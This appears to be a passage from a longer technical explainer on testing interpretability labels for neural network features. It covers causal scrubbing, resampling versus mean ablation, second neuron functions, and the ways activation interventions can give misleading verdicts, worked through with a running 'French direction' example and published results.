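Within-class resampling is the simplest case of a method that *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, designed the method as a standard test for explanations that cover many parts of a network at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple algorithm and matches its steps to parts of the network. A program then replaces each matched part's activation with its activation on a random input that gives the same value at that step of the algorithm. Parts that are unimportant according to the explanation receive activations from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

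Redwood Research argues that resampling an activation fits the usual meaning of "this doesn't matter" better than replacing it with a constant does. The more reasonable version of that claim is that later layers may depend on the activation having its usual range of values, but not on which input produced which value. If later layers didn't use the activation at all, replacing it with a huge number should be harmless, and few people would expect that. Resampling keeps the range and breaks only the link to the input. Replacing the activation with its mean removes the variation, and the mean may be a value that the network never produces, like 5.0 for French text in version B.

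One argument for replacing the activation with a constant instead is that a random activation can insert false information about the input, which Li and Janson call spoofing. If the random activation comes from an input with the same label, the false information concerns only what the label leaves out, so any damage it does is evidence that later layers use the variation the label doesn't explain.

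Causal scrubbing can also handle the leftover when the explanation predicts a number instead of a class. Redwood Research studied a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Part of their explanation was that an attention head writes the proportion of opening parentheses into the residual stream. The researchers wrote a function that predicted the head's output from this proportion. They kept the prediction for each input but replaced the leftover, the difference between the real and predicted outputs, with the leftover from a different input. Similarly, a tester could keep the class mean for a French token and add the leftover from any other token.

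Causal scrubbing usually measures loss, so the explanation does not have to account for every fluctuation in the predictions. Resampled noise raises the loss about as much on average as the original noise did, although on different inputs. The full explanation of the parentheses model recovered 72% of its performance, on a scale where 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers.

A second experiment examined *induction heads*, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. The first explanation of how they worked in a two-layer model recovered 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised the explanation to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include several more routes by which information could reach them. This recovered 86%, so most of what the first explanation had left out was useful structure.

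Resampling several features separately can hide noise they share. Suppose ten French directions carry identical noise with a variance of 1.44, and later layers add them up. The noise in the sum has a variance of 144. Taking each activation from a different token makes the noise terms independent, and the variance falls to 14.4. The French signal is then much less noisy than normal, so the explanation looks better than it should. Redwood Research warns of this effect, which a tester can avoid here by taking all ten activations from the same source token.

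Graded concepts cause a different problem, because causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs to which the explanation assigns exactly the same value. In version C, a yes/no label allows swaps between weakly and strongly French text, which would do damage even though the direction encodes only French. Labels for several degrees of French would fix this. Redwood Research also tried a version in which the explanation makes some swaps more likely than others, which could allow swaps between inputs with similar values.

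One of the method's developers later admitted confusion about what the scores mean, and whether a partial score indicates an explanation that is mostly right or basically wrong. For a single feature, the score can at least be compared with the explained variance.

### Searching for a second label

If removing the leftover raises the loss, the next step is to find out what the leftover varies with. The tester subtracts each activation's class mean from it and sorts the tokens in each class by the result. In version B, the top half of both the French list and the other list is all legal prose. A person or language model can read both ends of each list and suggest a second label.

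The tester then labels fresh tokens with the new concept and adds these labels to the regression. In version B, "legal prose" explains all the leftover variance. In version A, no candidate would explain much, but the best of many will explain a little by chance. The best of 1,000 unrelated labels would explain about 0.1% of the leftover variance in a sample of 10,000 independent tokens, and over 2% if correlations within documents make the sample equivalent to only 480 independent tokens.

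A second label also has to be simple enough to state, because a complicated enough predictor can always account for the leftover, whether or not the leftover means anything. The network's earlier layers predict it perfectly, even in version A.

Rare second functions are easy to miss. Suppose the French direction also rises by 4.0 on the names of French wines, which make up one token in a thousand. This adds 0.001 × 0.999 × 4.0² = 0.016 to the variance, or 0.4% of the total. Removing the rise on these tokens would barely affect the average loss, so the tester should also read the tokens with the largest leftovers one by one.

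**Testing the second label.** To test whether later layers use the distinction between legal and other text, the tester has to swap the second label while keeping the first, by lowering the activation on a French contract from 6.2 to 3.8 and raising it on a French chat message from 3.8 to 6.2. If the direction has a second function, the contract's continuation should become less legal and the chat message's more legal, while both stay French. If the leftover variance measures degree, as in version C, the edits should instead change how strongly the network predicts French. A better fit doesn't show that later layers use the distinction, and neither does replacing activations with means in version B. With separate means for legal and other text, every replacement equals the original activation, so the recovery score is 1.00 whatever later layers do.

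Later layers receive only one number from the direction, so they can treat "French" and "legal" differently only by combining that number with information from elsewhere in the layer's vector. Otherwise, both concepts affect the output in the same way. For instance, whichever concept activates it, the direction might make the model more likely to output words of Latin origin, which are common both in French and in English contracts.

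The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found pushes the output towards "John" both in text about password cracking and in questions about the Gospel. They therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. If someone had labelled this neuron "password cracking", its activations on Gospel questions would be part of the leftover, a second label would improve the fit, and removing the leftover would probably raise the loss. These results would suggest a second function, even though a single label that describes the neuron's effect covers both cases.

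### How common second functions are

Estimates of how many neurons have more than one function differ widely, mainly because researchers count different things. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) counted groups of texts that activate a neuron. They had GPT-4o describe what the most strongly activating texts had in common, split each description into single conditions, and grouped the conditions by similarity. The November 2026 studies by Goodfire and Anthropic looked more at what neurons do inside the network.

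| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Groups of conditions that activate a neuron, in three models | 2.2 to 5.5 per neuron, averaged by layer |
| Cammarata | Jobs of each neuron pole in Qwen3-32B | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |
| Tigges and colleagues | Ways in which a neuron interacts with other parts of the network | Most neurons have one, or one that matters far more than the rest |
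| Shone and Dunlap | Cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once | About 1% or fewer |

The high counts from Liu and colleagues do not show that many neurons have unrelated functions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had six descriptions, all about computer code, and three of them concerned comments or the "#" symbol that marks them. Another had three nested descriptions, covering the town of Rolla, towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. The researchers also chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer they examined, which may respond to more things than most. They did not intervene on the groups to see whether later layers treat them differently.

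Tigges and colleagues come closer to testing function. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar patterns into *modes*. Two kinds of text belong to one mode if the network handles them the same way, even if they look unrelated to a reader. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

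The figure from Shone and Dunlap covers only what a neuron contributes at one moment, so it may not include neurons that serve one concept in one context and another concept elsewhere.

Much of what looks like a second function may be an extension of the first. Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization* and gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Some apparent second functions came from a limitation of the tool used to find them. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool used only earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

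### Objections to the "already clean" view

Cammarata describes the 90% figure as a rough number from preliminary audits. It depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. It also counts positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative would count as two clean poles. A tester who gave that neuron a single label would still find a second function in the unexplained variance.

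inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim as a next step. The same post found that larger models need more neurons per token, even though these make up a smaller share of the total. The number needed to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss grew from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. A few clean functions per neuron could still leave a very large number of activations to explain on each token.

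Some neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look clean because each receives only part of the text. In two of these models, inneratom-ai replaced the model's own sorting of tokens with a standard clustering method and found that the neurons looked almost as selective within the clusters as before. Much of the selectivity in these two models therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not repeat this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

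The choice of texts, which testingthewaters questioned, can have a similar effect. Version B has no leftover on novels and news, so a tester who used only those texts would have no reason to look for a second function.

### Cases that stay undecided

If removing the unexplained part of the activation changes nothing, this shows only that later layers don't use it on the texts tested. They might use it on other texts, and no finite sample can rule this out.

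The opposite case, where the leftover variance is clearly useful but nobody can name what it follows, is also hard to resolve. It may reflect one concept that no one has thought of, or many influences that each help a little. A useful share of 0.5 could mean that half the leftover is noise, or that all of it is informative and the network responds to it twice as strongly as it should. Both would produce the same rise in loss and the same divergence.

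Degree and a second function can also be impossible to separate when they always occur together. If all strongly French text were legal prose, a tester could write a French contract full of English words, but the network's response to such unusual text might be weak evidence of how it normally uses the direction.

Some disagreements do not depend on evidence about the network. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which one person might count as one concept and another as two. The two people could still agree on every activation and the result of every intervention.

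## How an intervention can give the wrong verdict

The interventions described so far assume that the edit changes only what the tester meant to change, and that the output will change if the network uses the feature. If either assumption fails, a correct label can look wrong, or an incorrect label can look right. These failures usually leave signs in the measurements, and a second edit can often expose them.

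### Replacement values that never occur

In version B, the class mean replaces French activations of 6.2 and 3.8 with 5.0, a value the later layers don't normally receive. Suppose those layers contain two units that push the output towards French. One is active when the activation is within 1.0 of 6.2, and the other when it is within 1.0 of 3.8. At 5.0, neither is active. Substituting the class mean then harms the output as much as substituting the overall mean, so the recovery score is 0 and the tester rejects the label, even though the network does use the direction to detect French.

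Within-class resampling would give a score of 1.00 here, because every French token receives either 6.2 or 3.8 and one of the two units always responds. A large gap between the two scores indicates this problem. A histogram of each class's activations, which needs no further runs, shows whether the class mean falls in a range where the class has no activations.

Setting a feature to a natural value can still produce an unnatural vector, because that value may never occur together with the rest of the layer's activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions push a layer's vectors away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if, for example, later layers ignore the part that changed, but it can also activate pathways that the network does not normally use. The paper reduces the divergence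 in simple settings with an extra training loss, but it offers no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. Without one, a verdict is safer if it holds for class means, resampling and swaps between real inputs than if it comes from only one of them.

### Thresholds in later layers

In version A, replacing every French activation with 5.0 can mislead, even though 5.0 is a natural value for French. Suppose a later unit responds only above 6. Because of the noise, about 20% of French tokens exceed 6, compared with about 0.002% of other tokens. If later layers check whether the unit responded to any of the last 20 tokens, they detect French text 99% of the time and almost never raise a false alarm. The replacement stops the unit from responding to French, so detection fails even though the label is right and the network uses it.

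After the tester sets every French activation to 5.0, the unit never responds. The class means do as much damage as mean ablation, and the recovery score is about 0. The reason is that the average response to a range of activations generally differs from the response to the average activation:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(a) \mid y] \neq f\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid y]\big)$$

The two sides are equal if $f$ is a straight line. Within-class resampling keeps the range, so about 20% of French tokens still exceed 6 and the score is close to 1.

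A sweep would reveal this problem. The tester sets the activation to −1, 0, 1 and so on up to 8 on the same texts and records the output each time. If the output stays flat up to 6 and then changes, a replacement at 5.0 would have failed whatever the label. A histogram would not reveal the problem, because 5.0 is not an unusual value.

### Small changes that later layers absorb

The opposite error occurs when later layers correct small changes. Suppose they correct any change of less than 1.5 along the French direction. In version B, replacing activations with their class means moves each one by 1.2, so it does no damage and the recovery score is 1.00. This score does not show that the network ignores the legal pattern. Lowering a French contract's activation from 6.2 to 3.8 is a change of 2.4, which later layers do not correct, so the continuation could become less legal. A weaker feature,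 with class means only 1.0 apart, would seem to have no function at all.

Language models show this kind of robustness. Researchers call the flat part of the response an *activation plateau*. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether pushes towards feature directions leave the plateau more easily than pushes towards other directions. They rotated the residual stream vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction, kept its length constant, and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer moved. If the network responded smoothly, this distance would grow in proportion to a small push, whereas the KL divergence would grow with the square of the push and so start flat. A flat start in the distance is therefore not an artifact of the measure.

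They built candidate feature directions from differences in mean activations between matched prompts. The 33 concepts included wealth, gender, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. For each direction, they found the push at which the response reached a threshold, then did the same for mixtures of two directions. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the pushes needed along each direction alone, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the two parts of a mixture that just reaches the threshold. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

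$$\left(\frac{x_1}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{x_2}{r_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, a mixture of directions needs a push of the same size as a single direction does, after allowing for how sensitive the network is to each. If $p$ is above 2, mixtures need a larger push, so the original directions have a special role in the network.

| Directions | Mean exponent | Median exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.30 |
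| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised for a large response | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |

These figures are for Gemma-2-9B, and the result for matched prompts held in five other models. The effect is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either alone. The true $p$ could be higher if the candidate directions differ slightly from the true feature directions. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them.

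Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as evidence that networks correct interference between features, but they also consider that networks may simply return unusual vectors to the natural range. A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature, because their preliminary experiments found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

To detect absorption, the tester repeats the edit at several sizes along both the feature and random directions. Damage that stays near zero and then rises sharply suggests a plateau. The random directions should again leave out the original activation, because Lee and Heimersheim found that including its negative made the output change more. Very large edits bring back the first problem, since a French activation of 12 is no more natural than 5.0 in version B. Swapping the two most distant real values in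 a class gives the largest edit that avoids this. A second edit to an already edited vector may have an exaggerated effect, because plateaus in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* were flatter around real activations than around artificial ones.

### Duplicates and backups

Replacing an activation can also leave the output unchanged because another direction encodes the same concept. Suppose two perpendicular directions each have an activation of 5.0 on French and 1.0 on other text, and later layers treat a token as French if the sum exceeds 6. The sum is 10 for French and 2 for other text. Mean-ablating one direction sets its activation to 1.8, which changes the sums to 6.8 and 2.8, so the output stays the same. Ablating both gives every token a sum of 3.6, and the network no longer detects French. Swapping in a French activation on one direction also has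 no effect on an English token, because raising that activation from 1.0 to 5.0 only brings the sum to 6, which does not exceed the threshold.

The tester can recognize a duplicate because ablating both directions together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. To find the duplicate, the tester can ablate the feature's direction, train a classifier to detect French from what remains of the layer's vector, and then ablate the classifier's direction too. If the output still doesn't change, the tester can copy in the whole vector from a French token to check whether anything at that layer and position affects the prediction.

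A later component may also make up for the loss. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and others in which normally inactive backup components became active after an ablation. Such backups can make an important component look unimportant. The tester can check for them by repeating the ablation with later components fixed at their activations from the untouched run. If fixing these components increases the damage, they were compensating.

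An ablation can also be harmless because the model doesn't use the ablated information, rather than because it has a duplicate. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe could read a kind of distance information from the activations of transformers trained on sequences of brackets. Removing the 2, 4 or 8 dimensions that the probe relied on most had no effect on accuracy, whereas removing the same number of random dimensions caused substantial drops, so the models were not robust to removals in general. Removing 32 of the probe's dimensions still did much less damage than removing 32 random ones, which makes it unlikely that the models used the distance information in a more spread-out form.

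A positive control shows whether the ablation can detect an effect. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used SAE weights to predict which output token a latent promotes. They removed the latent on the prompt that activated it most, then compared this with removing another latent of matched size at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the first latent changed the predicted token's logit more. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched latent. If a tester reproduces an effect like this in the same layer but finds that ablating the French direction does nothing, they can at least rule out a faulty procedure.

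### A swap that opens an inactive route

The failures so far mostly make a good label look bad or hide a second function. A swap can also change the output exactly as the label predicts, although the network never uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It arises when a direction combines two others:

- A *disconnected* direction follows the concept, but later layers ignore it.
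- A *dormant* direction can change the output, but has the same activation on all natural inputs.

They illustrate it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The neuron $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant, and $h_3$ carries the signal. The input is 1 for English and 5 for French, matching the class means in the running example. The table shows the effect of copying parts of the French run into the English run.

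| What the tester copies | Hidden neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Only $h_1$ and $h_2$ matter here. In these coordinates, the English run is at (1, 0) and the French run is at (5, 0). Their projections onto the diagonal unit vector $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ are 0.71 and 3.54. Raising the English projection to the French value moves the point 2.83 along the diagonal, which adds 2 to each coordinate and gives (3, 2). The two runs differ only in $h_1$, but the edit puts half of that difference into $h_2$, a change that no natural input produces.

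Explained variance and the recovery score would not reveal that the network doesn't use the diagonal. If the inputs had the noise of version A, the label would explain 0.64 of the variance along the diagonal. Replacing its activations with class means would also give a recovery score of 0.64, because every edit along the diagonal disturbs $h_2$ in proportion to the edit's size. The diagonal would therefore match the benchmark exactly.

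The illusion also appeared in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names, first among the neurons of an MLP block and then in the residual stream. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space are disconnected. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the patch reversed the preference on average.

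| Patch | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP neurons, learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP neurons, all of them | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

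In the MLP block, removing the disconnected part from the patch eliminates most of the effect, and copying all the neurons has the opposite effect. In the residual stream, all three patches work. There, "disconnected" means only that three attention heads important for the task don't read that part, since at least one later component can read any given part of the residual stream.

Alternatively, the MLP block may contain two parts that both matter but normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where a signal at the same position cannot bypass the edit.

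### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, so a direction that follows this variation will usually have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues consider this a normal part of the geometry of representations.

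They also argue that the check rejects good directions. In the toy network, the direction of $h_3$ has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This keeps only 20% of the effect, although $h_3$ is the neuron that carries the signal.

This argument holds only if the remainder keeps its reduced length. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the full effect, an output of 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The check is still uninformative in this network, because the diagonal also passes after rescaling. The network has only one output, so the remainder of any direction lies along the same line, and the check cannot distinguish good directions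 from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP block writes 768 numbers, which gives the check much more information for telling them apart.

Their objections to the experiments concern what counts as success. They think changing 4% of the answers amounts to finding nothing, since distributed alignment search reached about 85% in their own work on another task. They also warn that a patch can remove half of a preference without changing any answer, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. GPT-2's preference was much stronger. The correct name was typically about 33 times as likely as the other, and removing 46.7% of the preference in logits would reduce that ratio to between 6 and 7. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect like this matters because several components often share a task, and three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

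The criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested each direction on the pair it was trained on. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer from the other prompt and would probably not work for other facts.

### When a part does more than the whole

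*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice to patch the residual stream, and chooses subspaces that are nearly independent of each other rather than those with the largest effect. Mixing a disconnected direction with a dormant one, as in the illusion, would produce two strongly dependent subspaces, so the method should avoid that mixture.

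Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned direction with a copy of the whole vector at the same place. Copying the whole vector involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' vectors and $w$ the gradient of the output measure, which gives the direction the output responds to most. For small changes, copying only the part along a unit vector $d$ has the effect

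$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

The effects of perpendicular parts add up to $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of copying everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than copying everything only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

For example, if $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, copying everything has an effect of 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and copying only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The illusion occurs if the output instead responds only to the second coordinate, so that $w = (0, 1)$. Copying everything then has no effect, but copying only along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

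If all pairs of inputs share one gradient direction, the largest possible excess depends only on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and the average change:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole vector}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At 60 degrees the ratio is 1.5, and at 80 degrees it is 3.4. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a task about movie reviews, distributed alignment search found a direction in the last layer with three times the effect of the whole vector. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that changing only the training objective removed most of the excess effect. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the effect grows, while their alternative objective is lowest when the effect matches the one the network itself produces.

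These results support the original warning but weaken the advice that came with it. Although the tests took place in the residual stream, directions trained with cross-entropy still had a larger effect than the whole vector at most places inside the network. Some had an effect where copying the whole vector had no significant one. In GPT-2, the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful removed 140.7% of the preference, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector. Most of its effect could come from the network, but the extra 17 points are not evidence that it isolates the concept better. The discrepancy is much worse for the MLP direction, which removed 46.7%, compared with −8% for the whole vector.

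Researchers can check the French direction by copying the whole vector between the same pairs of tokens. If copying only the component along the direction changes the output but copying the whole vector does not, the label is in doubt. Directions found from the difference in class means are less risky, because nobody selected them for their effect. If French text always shifts the vector along one line, then for small changes the formula gives such a direction exactly the same effect as the whole vector.

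### Completeness and selectivity

An edit can also fail by changing too little of the concept or too much of everything else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both with *validation probes*, classifiers trained on separate data that read properties from the edited vector. *Completeness* measures how close the probe's prediction for the target property is to the intended one. *Selectivity* measures how little the prediction for another property changes. If $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, then for an edit that switches a property to another value

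$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{p}_{\text{target}},\ p^*_{\text{target}}), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{p}_{\text{other}},\ p_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the prediction after the edit, $p$ the prediction before it, $p^*$ the intended prediction, and $m$ the largest shift possible. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of $C$ and $S$.

The experiment used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The other property was whether the noun closer to the verb, "keys", is singular or plural. The table gives each method's scores in the last layer, at the intervention strength that made the method most reliable.

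| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
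| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Making an edit stronger generally raised completeness until selectivity fell. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested a later method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. That method reached perfect completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of the grammatical tests.

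AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the large difference between them comes from the kind of edit. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because no English sentence has a subject without a grammatical number. The probes were not trained on vectors with number removed, so their predictions for them may be unreliable. The same applies to mean ablation of the French direction, which sets the activation on every token to 1.8, a value between French and English. If so, its low completeness is partly due to the probe.

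Probes are most useful when a swap has no effect on the output. If a probe still classifies the edited token as English, the edit was incomplete, and other directions may encode the language. If the probe classifies it as French but the output stays English, the network probably does not use the information the probe detects. If the output changes but a probe for legal prose also gives a different result, the edit was not selective, and the change in language may not have caused the change in output. The study covered only two properties with two values each, and a selectivity score does not cover properties for which nobody trained a probe.

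### Claims about inputs nobody tested

Even a sound intervention shows only what happened on the texts the tester used. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks into three levels. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. The lowest level concerns association, such as whether an activation predicts that a model will refuse a request. The next concerns intervention, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The highest concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

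A tester who causes refusals by editing activations can claim that the edit changes refusal under the tested conditions, but can't yet claim to have found the refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against new kinds of jailbreak. Several explanations may fit the results of the same interventions, and only inputs for which their predictions differ can separate them. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can show which one a feature responds to.

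The average effect can also hide opposite effects. If shifting the French direction raises the probability of a French continuation by 0.4 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest, the average rise is 0.2, and the label seems correct even though the edit has the opposite effect on 40% of prompts. A tester can measure the effect of a precisely specified edit on each prompt by running the prompt with and without it, so Joshi and colleagues are too pessimistic about such edits when they consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled data. But rerunning the prompt doesn't show whether the edit changed only "French".

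A tester should therefore report results for each kind of text separately and leave some kinds out of the text used to find the direction. If the shift works on all 300 news articles in a random sample, its failure rate on similar articles is probably below 1%. That result puts no limit on the failure rate for chat messages, poetry or computer code with French comments.
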